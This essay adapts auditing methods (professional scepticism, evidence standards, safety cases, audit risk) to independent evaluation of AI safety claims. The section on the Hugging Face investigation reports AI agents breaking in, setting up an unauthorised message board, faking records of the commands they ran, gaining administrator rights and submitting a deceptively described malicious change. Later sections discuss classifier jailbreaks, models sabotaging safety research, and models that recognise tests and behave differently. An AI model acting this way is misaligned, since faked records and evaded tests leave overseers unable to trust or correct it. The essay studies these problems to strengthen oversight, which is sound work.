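The dissertation also found that, in a subset of 291 auditors from three of the firms, those of higher rank were more trusting of other people, yet partners made the most sceptical judgements and decisions. Quadackers suggests that senior auditors learn cautious ways of gathering evidence that make up for their trust. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a summary of research from 2013 to 2015 by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), also concludes that experience generally leads to greater scepticism. If experience does have this effect, a firm may do better to train and keep its staff than to recruit suspicious people. Another possible explanation for the partners' scepticism is that they answer for the audit and have more to lose if it goes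 wrong.

### The outcome effect

An auditor who follows up a warning sign usually finds an innocent explanation. The work still takes time and can annoy the client. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to evaluate a staff member who had behaved sceptically. The staff member had the same evidence and behaved the same way in every version, but the extra work uncovered a misstatement in some versions and not in others.

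Supervisors gave lower evaluations when the staff's scepticism had not uncovered an error. Psychologists call this an outcome effect, meaning that knowing how a decision turned out changes people's opinion of how good the decision was. This is often reasonable, because a manager who cannot see what her staff knew may learn something about their judgement from their results. But these supervisors could see the information the staff member had, and it was the same whether or not there was an error to find, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Consultation between staff and supervisor did not eliminate the effect.

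On the pump maker's audit, the assistant who asked for the hauliers' records might go eight hours over budget and find that the December sales were real. Her supervisor would mark her down for it, and next December she might not ask for the records. The supervisor would probably never know, because skipping the check misses something only in a year when somebody has moved the sales, and most of the time nobody has.

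One obvious remedy, rewarding staff for "costly skepticism", can make matters worse. NC State's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021) defines the term as scepticism that was appropriate beforehand but added costs and did not identify a misstatement. In *Do rewards encourage professional skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that auditors rewarded for it became less sensitive to red flags and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones.

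The researchers' explanation is that the reward came as a pleasant surprise, and people who feel they are ahead tend to avoid risking what they have gained. Auditors see sceptical action as such a risk, so they avoided it on the next task. When a supervisor consistently rewarded costly scepticism, the auditors became less averse to risk and more sceptical. A firm that gives one prize a year for professional courage may therefore fail to increase scepticism, or may even reduce it.

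It is hard to get supervisors to reward scepticism consistently. NC State also describes a case-based survey in which audit seniors and managers who were sceptical by temperament, especially those in the habit of suspending judgement, rated appropriate scepticism more highly. Whether supervisors thought their own partner would approve also influenced their ratings. An audit assistant's willingness to check evidence with a third party may therefore depend on the opinions of somebody two levels above her.

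### What inspectors find

Inspectors review the files of finished audits, so their findings show what auditors did on real audits rather than in experiments. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. Its staff put this share at 29% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The UK's Financial Reporting Council grades audits on a different scale. At the largest firms, the share of audits it judged to need more than limited improvements fell from 33% in its 2019/20 inspections to 23% in 2022/23.

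The American figures do not show that two in five audits are bad, because both regulators choose many of the audits they inspect for their apparent risk and often examine only the difficult parts. The overall rate also depends on which firms are inspected. For the four largest US firms, the PCAOB's rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, far below the overall figure. A rise from one year to the next may reflect worse auditing, tougher inspectors or a different selection of audits. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong, since an auditor can do too little work on figures that happen to be right.

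These rates also don't measure how often a lack of scepticism was the cause. The PCAOB sorts deficiencies mainly by the standard breached and the area of the accounts, and a missing test looks the same in the file whether the auditor was credulous, overworked or ignorant. However, Nolder and Kadous cite reports from 2015 and 2016 in which audit regulators from around the world named a lack of scepticism as a frequent root cause. In an August 2017 brief, described in Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality*, PCAOB staff raised concerns about scepticism, particularly in areas that depend on managers' judgement. The same article notes that both inspections and laboratory studies have found experienced auditors accepting managers' explanations without checking them.

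The nearest thing to a count of how often auditors lack scepticism is an analysis of fraud-related SEC cases, published in 2001 and cited by Quadackers. Too little scepticism was the third most common audit deficiency, found in 60% of the cases. The most common was insufficient evidence, at 80%. But fraud had later come to light in all of these audits, so anyone reviewing them knows where the auditor should have looked and is open to the same outcome effect as the supervisors in the experiment. The analysis also lacks a comparison with audits where the auditor was just as trusting and nothing was wrong.

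The evidence suggests that a duty of scepticism does not ensure that auditors are sceptical. Auditors under this duty still accept explanations they should check, and firms sometimes punish those who do check. It is hard to say how much less sceptical auditors would be without the duty, because every auditor in these studies was subject to it.

### Evaluators whose tests find nothing

No published study appears to have run experiments like these on AI evaluators, measuring how they respond to a developer's explanation of an odd result or whether their managers mark them down for follow-up work that finds nothing. Any claim about how evaluators behave in these situations is therefore an inference from studies of auditors.

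The outcome effect seems the finding most likely to carry over to AI evaluation, because it depends on how people judge decisions and not on anything specific to accounts. Suppose an evaluator notices 20 oddities in a model's test results. Each has an independent 5% chance of pointing to a serious fault, and a follow-up test always reveals the fault if there is one. Following up all 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one fault. Yet on average 19 of the 20 tests will find nothing, and a manager who judges each test by its result will be disappointed by those 19.

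If each test takes two days, the evaluator spends 40 days for every fault she can expect to find. That is a short time to spend finding a fault that would let a model help someone make a biological weapon, but a long time to spend finding a quirk in how the model formats dates. The manager can make this judgement before the tests begin, so she could write down why a test is worth running and assess the evaluator's decision before anyone knows the result. Agreeing to the test in advance may not be enough, given that consultation failed to remove the effect among auditors. The experiments on rewards suggest that she would also have to assess decisions this way every time.

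Embedded evaluators also have reason to please the developer's staff, on whom they depend for access and explanations. An engineer who has answered five requests that led nowhere may be slower to answer the sixth, as the pump maker's finance director might be. An evaluator who wants to keep the relationship friendly could decide not to pursue the sixth oddity. Nelson's distinction is useful to her manager, because asking whether she has doubts will not reveal the ones she has decided not to pursue.

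Outcome-based rewards could also make evaluators too eager to find problems. Auditors normally issue clean opinions, whereas an evaluator who catches a model deceiving its users may get a widely read paper and press coverage. Evaluators might then prefer tests likely to produce striking results, or read too much into an ambiguous transcript, and neglect dull checks on the developer's procedures.

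There is less reason to borrow the distrust scale, because it measures suspicion of people, and much of an evaluator's work is deciding whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Someone who distrusts people might still trust a benchmark score. Researchers could test this by giving evaluators a set of test results, some with planted faults, and counting both the faults they caught and the sound results they rejected.

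## Testing a developer's safety claim as an auditor tests an assertion

### Assertions and the quality of evidence

No single test can show that a company's accounts are right, so auditors break the accounts into assertions, specific statements that they can test one at a time. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories. For the $2 million that customers owe the pump maker, existence means that the debts are real, and completeness means that the company has left none out. Valuation means that $2 million is an appropriate figure, given that some customers may not pay. Rights and obligations means that the company still owns the debts and has not, for example, sold them to a bank. Presentation and disclosure means that the accounts classify and describe the debts properly.

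Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. The auditor's letters to customers help test existence but do little to test completeness, because the auditor picks the names from the company's ledger and a customer missing from the ledger gets no letter. To test completeness, the auditor can start from the hauliers' delivery records and check that each delivery has a ledger entry.

AS 1105 requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of misstatement is higher, and can manage with less where the evidence is better. However, an auditor cannot make up for a weak kind of evidence by collecting more of the same. For example, ten emails from the finance director about one debt are only slightly better evidence than one email.

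In general, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than only from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. Before relying on the company's own records, the auditor must test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so. Asking the company's staff, in writing or in conversation, is never enough on its own to support an important assertion. For example, a signed statement from the finance director cannot settle whether the debts exist. Watching the staff is better than asking them, but watching a stock count shows the auditor only how they count on that day while an auditor is present.

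### Splitting up a safeguard claim

Suppose a developer publicly claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The main safeguard is a classifier, a second model that screens each request and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer's evidence is a log of 2,000 test requests, of which the classifier blocked 1,980.

AS 1105 lets auditors use assertions other than its own five if those assertions are good enough to identify the ways the accounts could be wrong. An evaluator could adapt four of the five and add one about deliberate attack, because users may try to get round a safeguard, a problem that has no equivalent for debts. The table lists the evidence for each part of the claim, most reliable first.

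| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is running (existence) | The evaluator's own requests to the released product; deployment records; engineers' answers | A dangerous request that reaches the model unchecked |
| It covers every route to the model (completeness) | The evaluator's requests through each route; contracts with companies that host the model; the developer's list of routes | A hosting company or internal tool that bypasses it |
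| The 99% figure is right (valuation) | New requests written by the evaluator; the evaluator's rescoring of the log; the developer's own scores | A much lower rate on the new requests |
| It withstands deliberate attack (no accounting equivalent) | Attacks by the evaluator's testers; reports direct from outside researchers; the developer's incident records | A jailbreak that works repeatedly |
| The published sentence describes the tests fairly (presentation) | The test files, compared with the sentence | Failed runs or whole kinds of request that the developer left out |

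The evaluator writes 300 new requests. The classifier blocks 198 (99%) of the 200 that are single messages in plain English, but only 72 of the 100 that spread a dangerous question over several harmless-looking messages. AS 1105 requires an auditor whose sources disagree to do the work needed to resolve the matter, so the evaluator goes back to the developer's log and finds that all 2,000 requests were single messages in English. The developer reported an accurate figure but published a broader claim than it had tested.

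The evaluator should not report 72% as the true rate, because they picked those 100 requests for being hard. Under AS 1105, auditors who select particular items because they look suspicious or risky cannot project the results to the remaining items. The developer's 99% has the same weakness unless the 2,000 test requests were drawn at random from the dangerous requests that real users send.

Interviews are weak evidence but can show an evaluator where to look. If two engineers say that the classifier checks all traffic and a third mentions a research team that works without it, the evaluator can test that team's access. The developer's incident records might show four reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers. Their outside origin makes these reports more reliable, but they reach the evaluator through the developer. For electronic information of this kind, AS 1105 requires the auditor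 to understand how the company received and stored it, and either to test whether the company has changed it or to test the controls over it. An evaluator could also ask researchers directly what they had reported. If a fifth researcher had sent a report that is missing from the records, the evaluator would have reason to doubt all the records.

Timing also affects relevance. The pump maker's accounts describe its debts on a fixed date, 31 December, but a developer may retrain its classifier a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds. For the safeguard claim, these conditions would include the versions of the classifier and the model behind it.

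### No agreed criteria or materiality

The evaluator also has to decide what "blocked" means. Suppose that in 60 of the 1,980 blocked cases the user received a refusal followed by some general background on the pathogen. If those 60 count as failures, the rate falls from 99% to 96%. When accountants disagree over difficult cases, they disagree about how to apply a published standard. Evaluators have no comparable standard for whether a partial answer counts as a block, which requests are dangerous or how hard a tester should try.

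Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. This would stop a developer from setting itself an easy test. But evaluators could still use different criteria from each other, so a customer comparing two developers could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in safety.

Readers could allow for such differences if evaluation reports explained them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems, published by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and early 2025. It scored how fully each report disclosed several kinds of information, from 0 to 2, without judging the quality of the evaluation. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had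 and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Readers could usually learn what the test was, but not how much time the evaluators had. These reports are old by the field's standards, and practice may have improved since.

The second gap is materiality. Auditors look only for material errors, those big or serious enough to influence the people who use the accounts. Many auditors start with a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit before tax, which is $200,000 for a pump maker with a pre-tax profit of $4 million. They then adjust for matters where size is a poor guide, such as fraud by a senior manager. Small errors can be material in combination, and the auditor can add them up because they are all in dollars.

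An evaluator cannot simply add up a safeguard's failures. If 20 requests get past a classifier, 19 might produce nothing beyond an undergraduate textbook, while one produces the step a would-be attacker was missing. A failure that depends on a lucky phrase may never happen again, but a jailbreak that anybody can copy could lead to thousands more. People who use the claim will also care about different failures. An insurer may worry most about frequent small losses, and a government about a single catastrophe.

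The evaluator can partly remedy this by writing down, before testing, which results would change the conclusion. For instance, the claim might fail if any reply contains a complete protocol that two biologists judge usable. This would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about the unclear threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, but each evaluator would still be using its own standard, whereas companies and their financial auditors already share a definition of debt.

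### Safety cases and the search for defeaters

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long had to argue for safety without a common measure such as money. Their main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to require an explanation of how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to set out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence supporting the smallest claims. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a similar structure of numbered claims and sub-claims.

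For the safeguard, the top claim might be that the model gives users no significant help with biological weapons. The claims below it would be that the classifier is running, covers every route and withstands attack. Even if all of these are true, the top claim does not follow, because someone could steal the model and run it without the classifier. The argument also needs a claim that the listed dangers are the only ones that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write such a claim into the tree and support it with its own evidence, so that a reader can see where the argument depends on it.

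Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, attacked the whole safety-case approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her objections include confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* also quotes her as saying that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". That comparison proves little by itself, since offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case.

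Safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the risk of confirmation bias in safety cases credible, though they reject some other criticisms of the method as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

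Critics often cite the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. He blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

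*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote the safety cases at great length. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed. Auditors tended to examine the process of producing a safety case instead of its substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier rail inquiry, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom assessed whether the safety case was adequate.

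Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used, and recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind people that the aim was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes his finding that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, shared responsibility for the failure, although BAE had given it the misleading impression that the work was complete. An evaluator in QinetiQ's position would need to count the unresolved hazards in the list itself instead of relying on the developer's presentation.

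Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, because the writers of a safety case are arguing in favour of the system. Outside reviewers help, but they usually review the case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the writers to search for defeaters throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting one, a reason to doubt that the claim has enough support. A transcript in which the released model explains how to make a weapon would rebut the safeguard claim. Evidence that the program that scored the 2,000 replies had last been checked on an earlier model would undercut it.

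Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example of an undercutting defeater. Engineers had validated their method of judging test results on the previous version of a system, but the requirements had since changed a little, so the validation no longer supported using the method. To catch such problems, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. The developer's log of single English messages would look much the same whether or not the classifier could stop a question spread over several messages, so it is no evidence on that point. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which the writers of the safety case must then answer.

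The writers record each defeater and its answer, which may be a change to the argument or to the system. Some doubts will remain, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as somebody has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. The audit standards do not require auditors to search for contradictions in this way.

Recording doubts doesn't help unless someone acts on them. The Nimrod's hazards were already listed as open when people signed off the safety case at a PowerPoint session. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would have required a decision on each open hazard first, but somebody would have had to enforce it. A team that believes its system is safe may also write defeaters that are too easy to answer. Haddon-Cave cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that a safety case needs people skilled at challenging its assumptions as well as people skilled at building it, and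 that the challengers are too often missing. Evaluators could fill this gap by writing the countercase themselves.

### Evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days gathering evidence at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

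The investigators had two main sets of records. The first came from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It contained about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

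On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An auditor would call these "specific items" and would not generalise from them. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then significantly expanded and revised their report.

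They then tested the new set for completeness, much as an auditor traces deliveries to the ledger. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, they concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. Under AS 1105, that would be an answer from the company, which is not sufficient evidence alone. The tracing gives it some support, because withholding many transcripts would have left messages that could not be matched to one.

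The agents under investigation had altered some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had faked the record to show a different command from the one they ran. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators acknowledged that a better fake might leave no trace. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had also gained administrator rights on the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or edited messages, but cannot rule it out.

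OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated the key findings of its separate *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and that the work by METR and Redwood informed the report's analysis. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation, so readers should not treat METR's work as confirmation of OpenAI's account.

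### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read the transcripts in six days. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long, and a million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

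These agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

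METR adds that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysis agents, and METR feared that reading about collusion might encourage more of it. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the reports were so long and hard to interpret that they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

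Auditors also rely on work they cannot fully repeat. AS 1105 sets rules for one such case, work by a specialist whom the company employs or hires. The specialist might be an engineer who values the pump maker's unfinished machines, or a biologist who decides for an AI developer which replies are dangerous. The auditor must assess the specialist's knowledge and skill, and whether the company could influence the conclusions. The auditor also tests the company data the specialist used and evaluates the methods and important assumptions. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when more depends on the specialist's work, when the specialist is less skilled, or when the company has more influence over the specialist.

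Under these rules, the work of METR's analysis agents needed a great deal of checking. Much of the report depended on it, the agents had worse judgement than human researchers, and the company under investigation had built the model and supplied about $400,000 of free credits to run it. The comparison with a company's specialist is imperfect because METR's staff instructed the agents, as an audit firm instructs its junior auditors. But an audit firm would not staff an investigation with juniors whom the client had trained and who had colleagues among the suspects.

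In June 2024, the PCAOB's *Release No. 2024-007* amended AS 1105 to address technology-assisted analysis of electronic information. Under AS 1105, one reason to test every item instead of a sample is that the procedure "can be automated effectively." A program that adds up every invoice gives the same total each time, and the auditor can check it on a few invoices with a calculator. It is much harder to check a language model's opinion about why an agent joined an attack.

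METR's findings deserve different degrees of trust. Another researcher with the same data could check the count of messages on the board. The account of what the agents were thinking rests partly on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol chose and summarised, and METR warns that these may give too charitable a picture. METR also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. More time would help, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

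Evaluators could also test their AI tools before relying on them. METR did this for one task, when it checked its method of reconstructing the times of agents' actions against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 of them. To test judgements about deception, an evaluator could have two people read a few hundred short, random passages and mark those that show an agent deceiving somebody, then compare their answers with those of the analysis agents. Running the same passages through another developer's model would show whether the errors were specific to the first model. Neither check would catch deception visible only across a whole transcript, which nobody on the team would have time to read.

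## How much confidence a clean result can support

An evaluator may check all this evidence and find nothing wrong. The developer would like to present that as proof of safety, but the evaluator has to decide how much it proves. Auditors have the same problem whenever they sign a clean opinion, because they test only part of a company's records and can always miss something.

### The audit risk model

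Audit risk is the probability that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. For that to happen, an error or fraud has to get into the figures, the company's own controls have to let it through, and the auditor's tests have to miss it. The audit risk model, a standard part of auditors' training, multiplies the probabilities of these three failures:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

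Suppose the auditor is planning tests of the pump maker's December sales. Staff can easily misdate a sale, and the sales director's bonus gives him a reason to, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. The company's accounts clerk compares invoices with dispatch notes only when she has time, so the auditor puts control risk at 0.5. The chance that the sales figure is materially wrong when the auditor arrives is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. To keep audit risk to 0.05, the auditor can accept a detection risk of at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 0.125, so the tests must catch a material misstatement at least seven times in eight.

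The auditor cannot change the first two risks, which depend on the company, but can lower detection risk by testing more. If 5% of the invoices are misdated, a random sample of 41 has an 87.5% chance of including at least one of them. If better controls reduced control risk to 0.1, the auditor could accept a detection risk of 0.625 and test far fewer invoices. The inputs are judgements, and many auditors use words such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers.

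Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 400 have a materially wrong sales figure. The auditor catches 350 of them and passes the other 50, which are 5% of all the companies. The auditor also passes the 600 companies whose figures are right, so 50 of the 650 clean opinions are wrong, or 7.7%. A bank that has just read a clean opinion needs the 7.7% figure, because it is the chance that the opinion is wrong.

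Accountants report their confidence at one of two levels, called reasonable and limited assurance, and do not publish a figure for it. A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts present the company's position fairly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and says only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 allows both levels and attaches no percentage to either, but it requires even limited assurance to be meaningful to the people who rely on it.

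AI evaluators often use the wording of limited assurance without calling it that, as in "We found no evidence that the model can help with a novel cyberattack". A hurried reader may take this to mean that the model cannot help with one.

### The missing base rates

Auditors can draw on past audits to estimate inherent risk. Large audit firms have examined thousands of companies, some of whose accounts later turned out to be wrong, and have learned where errors and fraud usually occur. An evaluator estimating the inherent risk that a new model will deceive its developer has only a few earlier models for comparison. Those models differ from the new one in training and ability, and nobody knows for certain how many of them tended to deceive their developers.

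*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators could earn trust in their forecasts of future models' capabilities by building a record of accurate forecasts, but that no such record existed at the time. It adds that there may be few generations of models before the dangerous ones arrive, which would leave little time to build that record.

Data on real use would help most, but OpenAI acknowledges that often only the company that built the model has it, because users' conversations are private. Adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for ways a model misbehaves, does not replace that data. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the method, and a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), notes that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and do not show how often the problems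 occur in real use.

Detection risk is also hard to estimate. To learn how often a test catches a tendency, researchers need models known to have it. They can train a model to misbehave, but a tendency trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed. In November Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI on a related question. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

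Nobody can calculate the real audit risk for a safety claim without base rates, but invented figures can still help show which assumptions matter most.

### One clean test, then ten

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging its developer's safety research when it gets the opportunity. Her test catches the tendency 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the tendency. The test catches 80 of those and misses 20, while the 900 models without it all pass. So 20 of the 920 clean results are wrong, and a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.2%. If the test also flagged one in ten of the models without the tendency, a clean result would lower the probability slightly less, to about 2.4%.

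If the model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches the tendency only 40% of the time. It misses 60 of the 100 bad models, so 60 of the 960 clean results are wrong, and the probability that a model with a clean result has the tendency falls only to about 6.3%. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can therefore make a clean result weaker evidence, because it may lead the model to behave differently.

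Running the test again can increase confidence, but how much depends on whether the misses are independent. If the model's chance of recognising the test is independent in each run, ten clean runs leave a probability of less than 0.1% that the model has the problem. With the original 80% test, they would leave about one chance in 90 million, which is too low to believe about an AI model.

The misses may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one shared blind spot hides the tendency from every run, and that otherwise each run catches it 80% of the time. A single clean run again leaves a 6.3% chance that the tendency is present, since the overall detection rate is still 40%. But ten clean runs leave 5.3%, and so would a thousand. The evaluator sees ten clean results whether or not the misses are independent, so she cannot tell from them whether to believe 5.3% or the figure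 that assumes independence. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had this problem, because one fraud lay behind all five suppliers' confirmations.

Barnett and Thiergart's list of the assumptions behind AI evaluations suggests where a shared blind spot might come from. Evaluators assume that they have thought of every way the model could cause harm. They also assume that their test tasks are good stand-ins, so that a model that fails a task could not do the dangerous thing by some other method, and that they have got the model to show its full ability. If each of these three assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, there is a 49% chance that at least one fails. A failure would not always hide the danger completely, but a 50% chance of a blind spot is not an unreasonable guess.

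Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, provided they understand the threats as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might notice routes that no human has considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to stop development where the defence is inadequate. They also think that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so their rule might have stopped much of the industry at once. Publishing the assumptions would be worthwhile even if regulators could not stop development, because outsiders could then look for threats that developers had missed.

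Adding a different kind of evidence reduces the risk more than repeating the same test. Suppose the evaluator also examines the model's internal workings, that this method has an independent 50% chance of being blind to the tendency, and that each method almost always detects the tendency when it is not blind. Clean results from both would leave about a 2.7% chance that the model has the tendency, half the chance that would remain after a thousand clean runs of the test alone.

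Rare behaviour is hard to catch even when a test has no blind spot. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a test of 300 runs will miss it 97% of the time. At that rate, a million uses by the public would produce about 100 incidents.

### Starting from doubt

The 10% starting point in these examples was the evaluator's guess. Auditing standards combine neutral and presumptive doubt, and an evaluator who leaned towards the presumptive kind might start with a 50% chance that the model has the tendency. One clean result from a test that catches the tendency 80% of the time would lower that to about 17%, and a second, independent one would lower it to about 4%. With the shared blind spot, the chance would still be one in three after ten clean runs.

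Strong evidence makes the starting point matter less. After three clean and independent 80% tests, the evaluator who started at 10% would be at 0.1% and the one who started at 50% would be at 0.8%, and they would probably make the same decision. When the evidence is weak, the starting point alone can determine the conclusion. If an evaluator does not state hers, readers cannot tell how much of the conclusion came from the tests.

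Presumptive doubt should mean treating the developer's claim as unproven and asking for enough evidence to convince someone who started from a much higher estimate of the danger. It should not mean assigning every bad possibility a probability of 50%. An evaluator who did that for ten unrelated tendencies would be 99.9% sure, before testing anything, that the model had at least one of them.

### Results that the developer selects

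So far the evaluator has seen every result. Suppose instead that the developer runs five different tests and publishes a single clean result. Each test has a 40% chance of catching the tendency if it is present, and misses are independent. A reader who thinks the published test was the only one will lower the probability of the tendency from 10% to 6.3%.

That would be a mistake if the developer chose the result because it was clean. A model with the tendency would fail all five tests only about once in 100 times, so the developer would have at least one clean result to show 99% of the time. With a sound model, it would always have one. The published result is therefore almost as likely either way, and the reader should still put the probability that the model has the tendency at about 9.9%. If the developer had published all five tests and all were clean, that probability would have fallen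 to 0.9%.

This assumes that the developer would publish just one result, however many were clean. If readers knew it published every clean result, they could infer that the other four tests had caught something. Since these tests never raise false alarms, a single published clean result would then show that the model had the tendency.

Honest teams can also select results in this way. A team that gets a worrying result may look for a fault in the test, find one and leave the result out, yet accept a clean result from an equally faulty test without checking. The developer could prevent this by announcing the test before running it and publishing the result either way. One clean result would then justify the full fall from 10% to 6.3%.

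### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, in 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to see whether they could tell tests from real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents using tools to carry out tasks. On ordinary chat, human reviewers scored 0.81, higher than any model. All the models guessed "test" too often.

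*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use on 746 transcripts, and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scores also depended on which company's model had produced the real-use transcripts, enough in some cases to change the ranking. Transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them.

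Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often a model would recognise a test without being asked, reasoning that a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to succeed unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. A model could hide its awareness by answering wrongly, which would make its score too low.

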